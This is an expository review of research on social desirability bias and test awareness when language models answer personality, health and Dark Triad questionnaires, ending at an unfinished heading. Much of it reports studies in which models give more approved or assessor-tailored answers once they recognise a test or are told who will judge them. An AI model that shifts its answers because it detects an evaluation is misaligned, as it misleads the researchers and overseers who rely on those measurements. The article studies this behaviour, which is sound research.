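# Social desirability bias and test awareness in questionnaires answered by language models

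## Questionnaires, response biases and language models as respondents

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that society approves of instead of accurate ones. Psychologists have tried to correct for it in people since the 1940s. It now also arises with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Researchers give these models personality and value questionnaires written for people and read the scores as descriptions of the models. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, which borrows its methods from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. One worry about such scores is test awareness, which means that a model may recognise from the questions alone that it is being assessed, and its answers may change as a result.

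### From answers to a trait score

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, with a rating scale. On a typical 5-point scale, 1 means that the statement describes the respondent very inaccurately and 5 means that it does so very accurately. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) illustrates neuroticism with the items "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The first item is forward-keyed, because agreeing with it raises the neuroticism score, and the second is reverse-keyed, because agreeing with it lowers the score.

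Suppose a respondent gives the worrying item a 4 and the cool-headed item a 2. Before averaging, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6, which turns the 2 into a 4. The neuroticism score is then (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, above the midpoint of 3. Real questionnaires are scored the same way but have more items. The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. The balance is often less even. For example, *semanticfa* (2026) counts 18 reverse-keyed items in a popular 50-item questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a free collection of items.

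The Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits, are neuroticism (proneness to worry and stress), extraversion (sociability and social confidence), agreeableness (warmth toward other people), conscientiousness (diligence and order) and openness (curiosity and imagination). In 1990 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg recovered these traits from the way people apply nearly complete sets of English trait adjectives to themselves and others. Their inventors meant the traits to be neutral, but most Big Five questionnaires are not. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) points out that people prefer low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits. A respondent who wanted to look good would therefore know which way to answer nearly every item.

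### Social desirability, with and without a motive

Psychologists have disagreed about whether the concept of social desirability has to include a motive, such as the respondent's wish to look good. Allen Edwards, who wrote an influential book on the subject in 1957, treated social desirability mainly as a property of items. Judges rate how desirable it is to endorse a statement, and the resulting scale value gives, in his words, "the position of the statement on the social desirability continuum". Studies in the 1950s found that people were more likely to say a statement was true of them the more desirable it was rated. *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items* set out to repeat these studies with newer questionnaires.

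Edwards had built a questionnaire to measure desirable responding, drawing on items about psychological symptoms. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, thought it ignored whether an answer was true of the person giving it. A student who denies having fitful sleep gets a point for desirability but may simply sleep well. Crowne and Marlowe therefore looked for behaviour that the culture approves of but hardly anyone manages, such as never having intensely disliked anyone. Someone who claims many such virtues is probably not describing themselves accurately. Their final scale has 33 true-or-false items. "True" scores a point on 18 of them and "false" on the other 15, so that a habit of saying "true" could not produce a high total. In a sample of fewer than 40 students, Edwards's scale correlated at −0.75 with a measure of anxiety and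 the new one at only −0.25, which fits the suspicion that Edwards's items partly measured symptoms.

Crowne and Marlowe held that their new scale measured a need for approval. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Crowne (1983) recalled that this interpretation required them to show that high scorers also sought approval outside questionnaires. In later experiments, high scorers conformed more and were easier to persuade.

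Delroy Paulhus then split the concept into impression management, the deliberate tailoring of answers for an audience, and self-deceptive enhancement, an inflated view of oneself that the respondent sincerely holds. His 1984 article, *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, supports the split with a factor analysis of existing desirability scales and a comparison of students who filled in the scales anonymously with students who did so publicly. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most when the answers were public.

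The need for approval applies to a language model only if there is separate evidence that the model has such a need. Impression management presupposes an intention to influence an audience, and self-deception presupposes a false belief about oneself, whereas Edwards's scale values presuppose nothing about the respondent. Modern definitions differ in the same way. Perinelli (2026), in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, quotes one from Paulhus, "the tendency to give positive self-descriptions", and a more recent one that includes a conscious or unconscious motivation. Only Paulhus's wording can be applied to a program without changes. Ye and colleagues similarly use psychological terms in general to describe systematic patterns in a model's output, without making claims about an inner state.

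For a model, social desirability bias can mean that answers move toward the socially approved end of the scale when conditions change in a way that should not alter an accurate description. Paulhus's comparison of anonymous with public answers tests for this kind of shift, as does the experiment by Salecha and colleagues, who varied how many questions a model saw at once. A desirable profile on its own is weaker evidence of bias. In 1983 Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared people's self-reports with ratings by their spouses and found that desirability scales pick up real differences in personality, such as lower neuroticism. Similarly, a model trained to be polite and patient may be accurate when it rates itself agreeable, and checking this requires an outside standard, such as its behaviour.

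*The Self-Report Method*, by Paulhus and Vazire, distinguishes response sets from response styles, and the distinction applies unchanged to models. A response set is a distortion tied to one situation, such as a job applicant's exaggeration, while a response style persists across time and settings. Answers that shift when a model detects a test would be a response set. A bias that training has built into every answer would be a response style, and comparing test conditions could miss it.

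### Acquiescence, and why keying does not remove desirability

Some respondents tend to agree with statements whatever the statements say. This is acquiescence, or yea-saying. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that the effect in people is around 10%. Meyer and colleagues use a broader notion, directional response bias, which covers a lean toward either end of the scale regardless of content. They write an answer as

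x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) the respondent's trait level, k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, b is the directional bias and ε is noise. The trait pushes answers to the two sorts of item in opposite directions. The bias pushes them in the same direction, so it cancels when the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers, provided there are equally many of each.

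Social desirability bias does not cancel. The approved reply to "I worry about things" is to disagree and the approved reply to "I keep my cool" is to agree, which is exactly how a calm person answers. In the formula, a desirability shift d would sit beside the trait, as k(θ + d − m), and no amount of balancing separates d from θ. With the noise left out, three respondents show the difference:

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism score |
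|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (trait level 2), no bias | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average (trait level 3), agrees one point too much | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Average (trait level 3), shifts one point toward the approved end | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The yea-sayer gets the correct score of 3, and the two answers of 4 reveal the bias. On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, the same respondent would have scored 4. The respondent who shifts toward approval gives the same answers as the calm one. The formula is a simplification because real items differ in how desirable they are, as Edwards's scale values show. Some corrections use those differences.

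### Reliability, validity and factor analysis

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One way to check it is to give the same questionnaire twice: 31 of Crowne and Marlowe's students retook their scale after a month, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.89. A more common check needs only one sitting. If all the items measure one thing, respondents who score high on one item should tend to score high on the others, and Cronbach's alpha summarises how far they do. When the items have equal variances, alpha for n items with an average correlation of r is

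α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. With an average correlation of 0.1, alpha is about 0.53. By convention, 0.7 is adequate. A high alpha shows that the items are correlated, but not why. Meyer and colleagues stress that a directional bias can produce a high alpha just as a trait can. If some respondents agree with everything and others with little, forward-keyed items will correlate strongly whatever they are about.

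Validity is the harder requirement that a score measures the trait it is named after. Psychologists gather several kinds of evidence for it, above all agreement with other methods. For example, Paulhus and Vazire report that people's Big Five self-reports correlate at about 0.40 to 0.60 with pooled ratings by others who know them well. A questionnaire validated in one group must also be valid in the next group that takes it. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that this requires measurement invariance, which means that a given trait level must produce the same pattern of answers in both groups. Researchers check for it when they give a questionnaire to a new human population, and language models differ from people far more than human populations differ from one another.

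Factor analysis models the correlations among many items as the result of a few unobserved variables, called factors. Sühr and colleagues write the model as X = λW + ε, where X holds the answers, W the factors and λ (lambda) the loadings. When the variables are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between an item and a factor. In good human data on a Big Five questionnaire, five factors appear, each item loads strongly on one of them, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign.

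### What counts as a respondent

Alpha and factor analysis both use the differences between rows in a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. What counts as a row is obvious for people but not for language models. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each reply draws a new individual, and they note that published work has made both assumptions.

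Many studies treat each model as one respondent, with its own row in the data. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with 20,993 people, giving the models each item in a fresh session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Differences between rows then come from differences between the models, such as size, training text and later tuning, and are the nearest equivalent to individual differences among people. But 56 is a small sample for factor analysis, and models from the same developer are hardly independent. A single reply to each item is also unreliable, because models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. To address this, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) averages 30 replies to each item at temperature 1.0.

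Those repetitions can serve as rows, but they then differ only through the randomness in one model's replies, which may be very small. In *The Ethics Engine* (2025), ten runs of the same questionnaire with the same prompt often had standard deviations below 0.1 on 7-point scales. Sühr and colleagues found so little variation between plain runs, even at higher temperatures, that they could not carry out a factor analysis. Repeated runs are well suited to comparing one model under two conditions, which is how Salecha and colleagues used 30 trials per model. *The Ethics Engine* also treats the near-identical runs as evidence of stable expressions embedded in the model. Repeatability alone is not enough to support a claim about values, since a program that answered 4 to every item would also be perfectly repeatable. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric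 Profiling* (2026) is more cautious. Across nine models, repeated administrations carried stable information about which model was answering, but the profiles also depended on the language of the questionnaire.

The remaining option is to have one model play many people. Sühr and colleagues put short self-descriptions such as "I love to hike" before the items and collected 100 completed questionnaires per setting. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses richer personas based on 272 real people. The prompt contains a person's answers to one questionnaire, and the model fills in the others as that person. Personas supply plenty of variation, but the researcher introduces it. If sociable personas also come out as cheerful, the model has probably learned that sociable people tend to be cheerful, which does not show that the two traits go together in the model's own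 conduct.

Answers in persona studies also vary at random, and repeating each persona separates this noise from differences between personas. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) put 15 questions to 1,000 personas three times each, in separate calls to GPT-5-mini, for 45,000 responses. Any difference among a persona's three replies to the same question is noise. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) expresses the result of such a design as an intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between personas. For features of the personas' writing, the average share was 0.505 in the most consistent model and 0.166 in the least consistent, so most of the apparent variety in the latter was due to chance.

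The same approach works with models as rows. *Machine individuality* (2026) splits models' ratings of words into what all models agree on, each model's general lean up or down the scale (the b in the formula above), each model's own reactions to particular words, and noise. The models' own reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average.

A reliability figure for a language model therefore means little unless we know what each row of the data represents. The same model could have an alpha of 0.9 across a thousand personas and an undefined alpha across thirty identical runs, because correlations between items can't be computed when the answers never vary.

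## How answers change when a model can tell it is being assessed

In 2024, Salecha and colleagues compared each model's answers under different conditions and argued that language models detect personality tests and, because of this, give more socially desirable answers. Newer versions have since replaced all eight models they tested, but researchers still discuss their result in later studies.

### The batch-size experiment

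Salecha and colleagues split a questionnaire of 100 Big Five items from the IPIP, each with a 5-point scale, into batches and varied the batch size from 1 item to 20. The model therefore saw anywhere from a single statement to a fifth of the personality test at once, along with the rating scale. Every batch went into a new session, so the model never saw its answers to earlier batches. The instructions were close to those that people receive, with an added request to reply with exactly as many numbers as there were items.

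GPT-4's average scores moved toward the approved end on all five traits, listed here from the largest shift to the smallest:

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift in points | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +0.96 | 1.42 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 | 1.11 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +0.77 | 1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 | 1.20 |
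| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.73 | 0.89 |

The last column divides each shift by the standard deviation of that trait among people. The average shift is 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Salecha compared it to talking to an average person who, after five questions, is suddenly in the 90th percentile for extraversion. That somewhat overstates the result. If scores are normally distributed, a gain of 0.89 standard deviations moves an average person to about the 81st percentile, and a gain of 1.20 to about the 88th.

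For the comparison across models, the batch sizes were 1 and 10:

| Model | Average shift in points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Most of GPT-4's shift had already appeared at 10 items. Within each family, the larger or newer model shifted more, with the most striking increase from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The figures at the bottom of the table are averages of absolute differences, which count movement in either direction as positive, so a value of 0.12 points is much weaker evidence of a shift toward socially desirable answers than GPT-4's trait-by-trait scores.

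The shift persisted with paraphrased items, three ways of ordering the items and temperatures from 0 to 1.2. The result with paraphrased items suggests that a model can show the shift without having memorised the exact wording.

GPT-4's scores shifted by 0.81 points with the standard mixture of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and by 0.76 with only forward-keyed items. When Salecha and colleagues reversed every item by adding negations, the shift fell to about 0.38 points, or 0.54 human standard deviations. They conclude that acquiescence cannot be the whole explanation, since a shift remained in every version.

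It is less clear why reversal halved the effect, but something about the negated sentences themselves probably weakened it, such as the difficulty of working out what disagreement with a negation means. The results don't fit another explanation, that larger batches made GPT-4 agree more as well as answer more desirably. Extra agreement would enlarge the average shift on a forward-keyed questionnaire and reduce it on a reversed one, because the approved end is the high end on four of the five traits. The standard mixture should then fall between the two, but its shift was slightly larger than that of the forward-keyed version.

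### Recognition and the explicit cue

Two further tests connect the shift to test awareness. In the first, Salecha and colleagues measured how often models could recognize that questions came from a personality survey. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 did so more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time.

Models that recognised the survey more often tended to shift their answers more, but not consistently. Claude 3 Haiku shifted less than GPT-3.5, although it recognised the survey about twice as often if the recognition figure for Claude 3 covers Haiku. A model that can identify a survey when asked about it may also fail to notice one while filling it in. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) provides some evidence of unprompted recognition. Characters played by a language model answered a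 long series of scenarios in one conversation, and they often remarked that they were being evaluated, more so as the session went on. A character whose description made it wary of exploitation remarked on this most, so the rate of recognition may depend on the persona as well as the model. Each character answered each item only once, so the study shows that unprompted recognition can happen but does not reliably measure how often.

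In the second test, the researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Its scores moved toward the desirable end even when the prompt contained only one item. The effect was about as large as when GPT-4 saw five items without being told. In the Stanford HAI interview, Salecha's co-author Johannes Eichstaedt treats this as confirmation that models "catch on" to the test.

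### Other explanations of the batch-size effect

Putting more items in a prompt reveals that the model is being tested, but it also shows the model its earlier answers and gives each statement context it would lack on its own. Either of these last two effects could change the scores even if the model were unaware of being assessed.

Consistency is the better documented of these rival explanations. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, distinguishes three formats: single items in separate contexts, a sequence of questions in one conversation, and a battery of questions presented together and answered in one reply. In a sequence or a battery, the model predicts each new answer from text that includes its earlier answers.

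Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, both with every item in isolation and as a continuing conversation. Most models answered more consistently when they had the conversation history. For example, when the researchers reworded the answer options, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 12% of items in isolation but on 70% with history. The history also changed the models' personality profiles, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

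Sandhan and colleagues then falsified the history so that the model appeared to have given the neutral answer to every earlier item. The models had previously chosen that answer two or three times in 120, but with the false history the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. The questionnaire was equally easy to recognise with either history, so earlier answers alone can change later ones substantially.

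Trying to stay consistent with earlier answers would push a model's scores toward the approved end only if those answers already leaned that way. GPT-4's single-item scores in the 2024 experiment did lean slightly in that direction on four traits, and a model that tries to match its earlier answers could turn a slight lean into a strong one. Extraversion is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4 started at exactly 3.00 and still rose by 0.73. The lean would have to carry over from other traits, as when a model that has just rated itself kind and diligent goes on to rate itself sociable.

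The order of answers within a batch could help separate recognition from consistency. When 20 items arrive together, the model has read all of them before it answers the first. If recognition causes the shift, the first answer should already be more desirable than the answer to the same item alone. If consistency causes it, the shift should build up from the first answer to the last. Salecha and colleagues randomised the item order in some runs and have published the conversations, so anyone could check this. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) offers another option. It measures the correlation between a model's self-reports and its behaviour, first with both in one session and then with each in a separate session under the same settings. It attributes the difference between the two correlations to the model seeing its earlier answers.

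The single-item scores may also be a default that does not describe the model at all. GPT-4's five single-item scores lie on average 0.27 points from the midpoint of the scale, compared with 1.08 points at 20 items. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond BFI* that models often refuse to answer the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, on the grounds that a language model has no personal opinions. When the instructions require a number, the midpoint, 3, is the closest answer to a refusal. Acquiescence alone would also produce an average near 3 on a balanced questionnaire.

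On this reading, a batch of 20 items makes clear what kind of self-description the prompt asks for, and the model then describes itself as patient, diligent and calm, as its training has made typical. The shift would be a move away from an uninformative answer, and the 20-item profile might even be more accurate. Sandhan and colleagues provide limited evidence on this point from a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo played 32 fictional characters whose traits human annotators had rated. Answers given with the conversation history were slightly closer to the human ratings than answers to isolated items, with an average error of 6.45 against 6.94 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6.42 against 6.67 for GPT-4 Turbo. Random answers had an error of 8.21. These results concern the accuracy of a portrayal, which may differ from the accuracy of a model's description of itself.

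The explicit cue produced a shift toward socially desirable answers even with a single item, when there were no earlier answers to match and the prompt was hardly longer than before. Neither consistency nor length is therefore necessary for the shift. But the cue's effect was only about as large as that of presenting five items, so consistency may still add to the shift as the batch grows from 5 to 20.

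The effect of the cue is much weaker evidence against the idea that the model answers 3, the midpoint, by default. Telling GPT-4 that it is completing a Big Five survey announces an assessment and also explains the purpose of the isolated statement. Either piece of information could have moved the answer away from 3. A better control would explain the statement's purpose without announcing an assessment, for instance by presenting the statement as part of a character sketch for a novel. The GPT-4 result is good evidence that context changes a model's self-description in the socially approved direction, but weaker evidence that the model answers differently because someone is assessing it.

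### Whole forms and single items on later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment, in which batch size gradually increases, on models released in 2025 or 2026. Ma and colleagues found that the number of questions per prompt and the conversation history changed Big Five Inventory scores in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which extends the general finding to one more model. Other researchers have compared single items with whole questionnaires.

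*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) is the closest replication. In April 2025, O'Malley gave four OpenAI models questionnaires on anxiety (GAD-7), depression (PHQ-9), alcohol use (AUDIT) and lifestyle (FANTASTIC). The prompt asked the model to imagine being a random member of the public. In one condition he sent each item in a separate call, and in the other he put all the items in one prompt, with 100 trials of each. The table below gives the single-item score first, then the whole-form score. Higher scores are worse on the GAD-7, PHQ-9 and AUDIT, but better on the FANTASTIC.

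| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | Published mean for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 (men), 3.2 (women) |
| Depression (0–27) | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 2.7 (men), 3.1 (women) |
| Alcohol use (0–40) | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (0–100) | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

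The models gave significantly healthier answers on the whole form in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The two exceptions were on alcohol, where GPT-4o's shift was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking on the whole form. Model size alone did not predict how much answers shifted. The large reasoning model o1 shifted least on anxiety and depression but most on alcohol, so no single adjustment could correct all four models.

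O'Malley considers two explanations besides the model recognizing an evaluation. A longer prompt may pull the answers toward a formal clinical register, or a mixture of positive and negative items may pull them toward the middle of the scale. The single-item answers on anxiety and depression were themselves at or slightly above the middle, which again suggests a default. The alcohol answers don't fit that pattern, since the single-item totals range from 2.5 to 13.1 on a scale with a midpoint of 20. He considers recognition the simplest explanation, but he relies for support on the explicit cue in the 2024 experiment, with the weaknesses described above.

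The healthier scores on the whole form do not by themselves demonstrate a bias, because in this experiment they were also more realistic. An accurate answer for a random member of the public should be near the population average, and in the same 14 comparisons the published mean for the whole form is closer to that average than the mean for single items. O'Malley treats the human figures only as a rough reference, because the prompt did not specify age, sex or country. On single items, all four models described a typical person as having moderate to severe anxiety. Seeing the whole form could have made them recognise a familiar questionnaire and produce more realistic scores for it.

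*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on newer systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-5-class models, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0. The models answered in an assigned role, so their absolute scores mean little, but the difference between formats is informative. ChatGPT in its extended thinking mode scored 12 out of 21 on the anxiety questionnaire when given one item at a time and 0 when given the whole form. Its score on a worry questionnaire fell from 80, the maximum, to 16, the minimum. Grok 4 Expert's anxiety score fell from 7 to 0, while another Grok version's stayed at 7. Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok frequently identified the complete questionnaires, and they link the healthier answers to this recognition.

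Gemini also identified the questionnaires but often continued to report severe symptoms. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 15 on anxiety when given the items one at a time and 19 when given the whole form, while Gemini 3.0 Fast's score rose from 7 to 16. Recognising a test is therefore not enough to make a model give socially desirable answers. Gemini may have stayed closer to its assigned role, or reporting symptoms in its first answers may have made it more likely to report them in later ones.

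### Telling a model who will read its answers

A more direct test of impression management keeps the items the same and changes the information the model is given about its audience. This adapts Paulhus's comparison of anonymous and public answers to language models.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for social desirability bias, one of 30 biases they covered. From the 33 items of the Crowne–Marlowe scale, they removed 17 that refer to emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions that a language model cannot have. For each of the remaining 16, the model answered on a 7-point scale whether the statement was true of it. They told the model in one version of the prompt that its answer would stay confidential, and in the other that its answer would become public and could be traced back to it. The score runs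 from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 only if the model admits to undesirable behaviour in private and claims desirable behaviour in public.

GPT-4o scored 0.09, where random answers average about 0. Social desirability ranks 23rd of the 30 biases by average score across models. The 2024 models therefore answered in much the same way whether the answer was private or public. This is consistent with the batch-size result, because the Crowne–Marlowe items look like a test in both conditions. If recognizing a test is enough to make a model give the most socially desirable answers, promising confidentiality should have little further effect.

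A more recent comparison suggests that the content of the questions matters. *GenPT* (2026) presented questionnaires under two framings and measured whether the answers drifted in one direction, using an index on which 0.5 means no drift. Big Five answers drifted mildly, scoring 0.60 and 0.61. Answers to questions about suicidal thoughts drifted strongly toward healthy responses. The socially approved answer is much more obvious on those questions than on questions about extraversion, for example.

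*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) gave the audience a reason to care about the answers. The study tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5 on the Dark Triad, three socially disapproved traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation for personal gain), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy). Each trait had about 1,000 items, each describing an everyday situation and offering four responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. The score is the share of high-trait responses chosen.

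The baseline prompt assured the model that its answers were private and would "not be judged, scored, or shared". Four other prompts described an assessment with consequences, without telling the model how to answer:

- selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre;
- a court's review of readiness for lighter custody and a return to society;
- selection of a senior manager for a restructuring that will hurt employees;
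- a forensic evaluation that could lead either to severe punishment or to clinical treatment.

The first two reward a good impression, while the other two might reward a bad one. In the baseline, Machiavellianism had the highest median score and psychopathy was close to zero in most models. Relative to that baseline, the scores changed as follows:

| Trait | Treatment-centre job | Return to society | Restructuring job | Punishment or treatment |
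|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Lower in most models | Smaller falls, a few slight rises | Higher in most models | Mixed |
| Narcissism | Lower in most models | Smaller falls, a few slight rises | Higher in most models | Mixed |
| Psychopathy | Lower in all models, often from near zero | Mostly small falls, but rises in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 | Varied, with many small changes and some falls | Varied, with many small changes and some falls |

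The job prompts generally had larger effects than the court prompts, and the pressure to look good worked more consistently than the pressure to look bad. For example, Mistral Large 3's psychopathy score was relatively high in the baseline and dropped substantially in both settings that rewarded a good impression.

To check that such changes were more than noise, Popa and colleagues compared each answer with the baseline answer to the same item. Let u be the number of items that flip from a low-trait to a high-trait response, and d the number that flip the other way. McNemar's test asks whether the flips favour one direction more than chance would allow. Their measure of direction simplifies to

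Q = (u − d) / (u + d + 1)

and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 items flip down and 10 flip up. The score falls by 3 percentage points, and Q is −30/51, or about −0.59. If instead 10 items flip down and none flip up, the score falls by only 1 point but Q is about −0.91. A strong value of Q therefore means that the changes were one-sided, and says nothing about how many answers changed.

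The models responded less to the prompts that rewarded a bad impression, perhaps because the hints were too vague or because training had made the models less likely to present themselves as callous. A follow-up explicitly told them to project a ruthless profile for the restructuring job, or to simulate serious psychological impairment for the court. In the job setting, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. The increases in the court setting were smaller but substantial. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, since between 37% and 61% of its answers were missing or filtered, particularly in the court setting, though its remaining answers shifted as strongly as any other model's. The models can clearly produce dark profiles when asked. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) also uses direct instructions of this kind,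 which measure what a model can do on request, while the implicit prompts test what it does unasked.

These results avoid the main weakness of the batch-size experiment, because the items and answer options were identical in every condition. All four prompts announced an assessment, yet scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism mostly fell when the employer was a treatment centre and rose when the employer wanted someone to carry out painful cuts. This complicates the idea that test awareness pushes answers toward general social approval. The models seem to infer what the assessor is looking for and answer accordingly. Psychologists call hints about the expected result "demand characteristics" and have long known that they influence people in experiments.

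The private baseline is also a framing. Its assurance that there are no right or wrong answers is a stock phrase of psychological questionnaires and could itself signal a test. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports a similar problem in models simulating survey respondents. Asking the models to be truthful or sincere often concentrated their answers on the desirable options, perhaps because the request drew attention to the evaluation, although the study did not test that explanation. If the same happened in the private baseline, differences from it would understate the effect of assessment.

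The shift could also overstate social desirability bias, because part of the shift may be role-play with no attempt to impress anyone. When a prompt makes the model a candidate for a job in mental health care, an accurate portrayal of that candidate probably includes less manipulation than average. Researchers could measure the effect of role-play separately with a prompt in which the model already works at the treatment centre and nobody is assessing it.

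## What models know about published questionnaires

A model that slants its answers toward approval needs to do more than recognise a personality survey. Four separate things can happen when it receives an item such as "I worry about things", and discussions of test awareness often run them together:

- The model recognises where the item comes from.
- It knows which trait the item scores, and in which direction.
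- It knows which answer people approve of.
- It changes its answer because of that knowledge.

Someone who has never seen a questionnaire item can still work out that it concerns anxiety and that disagreeing makes a better impression. A psychologist who has taught the Big Five for years knows an item's source, the trait it measures and the socially desirable answer, but may still answer honestly. Evidence that a model recognizes an item's source, identifies the trait, knows the desirable answer or shifts its response toward that answer is therefore weak evidence for the other three.

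Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured much of this knowledge directly in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. Contamination means that a model's training text included the test, which is likely for popular questionnaires because their items and scoring rules are easy to find online. The study covered 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four questionnaires: the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (on values such as security and achievement), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad. The results below are averages over the four questionnaires.

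| Task | Measure | Average model | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall an item from its number | Similarity to the real item | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a definition of the trait |
| Fill in a masked keyword | Share correct | 0.39 | 0.79 | No known guessing rate |
| Match an item to its trait | F1 score | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Score the answer options | Average error in points | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a 5-point scale |
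| Hit a target score | Average error in points | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a 5-point scale |

### Remembering the wording

In the recall task, Han and colleagues gave each model only a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item's exact wording. They turned the model's attempt and the real item into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computed how similar the two were. A score of 1 meant that the two had the same meaning. As a baseline, they compared each item with a short definition of its trait. The average model's attempts were no closer to the real items than these definitions were, so they typically captured the topic of the item and little else.

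GPT-5 is a clear exception, scoring 0.67 on the Big Five Inventory against a baseline of 0.32. Some other high scores are based on very few answers, because the analysis leaves out refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire but refused 96.9% of the time, which leaves three answers out of 96. A low score does not mean that a model would fail to recognise an item when it saw one, because a model could know all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and still not know which one is number 17.

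Filling in a missing word is closer to recognition. A psychology expert chose the most informative word in each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and the model had to fill it in. Nobody knows how often a model would succeed if it had never seen the questionnaires. In place of a guessing rate, Han and colleagues report the 10th percentile of the 21 models' scores, which ranges from 0.16 on the Big Five Inventory to 0.41 on the values questionnaire. But the weakest models may have seen the items too, and some missing words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. Newly written items in the same style, with similar words masked, would make a better baseline.

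Han and colleagues found the strongest signs of contamination on the Big Five Inventory and the values questionnaire, and suggest that models have seen these more often. The main papers on these two questionnaires have 12,560 and 7,087 citations, compared with 4,226 for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 3,369 for the Short Dark Triad. But signs of contamination do not always increase with citations. In the keyword task, models did no better on the Big Five Inventory (0.34) than on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (0.35).

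### Knowing the trait and the scoring

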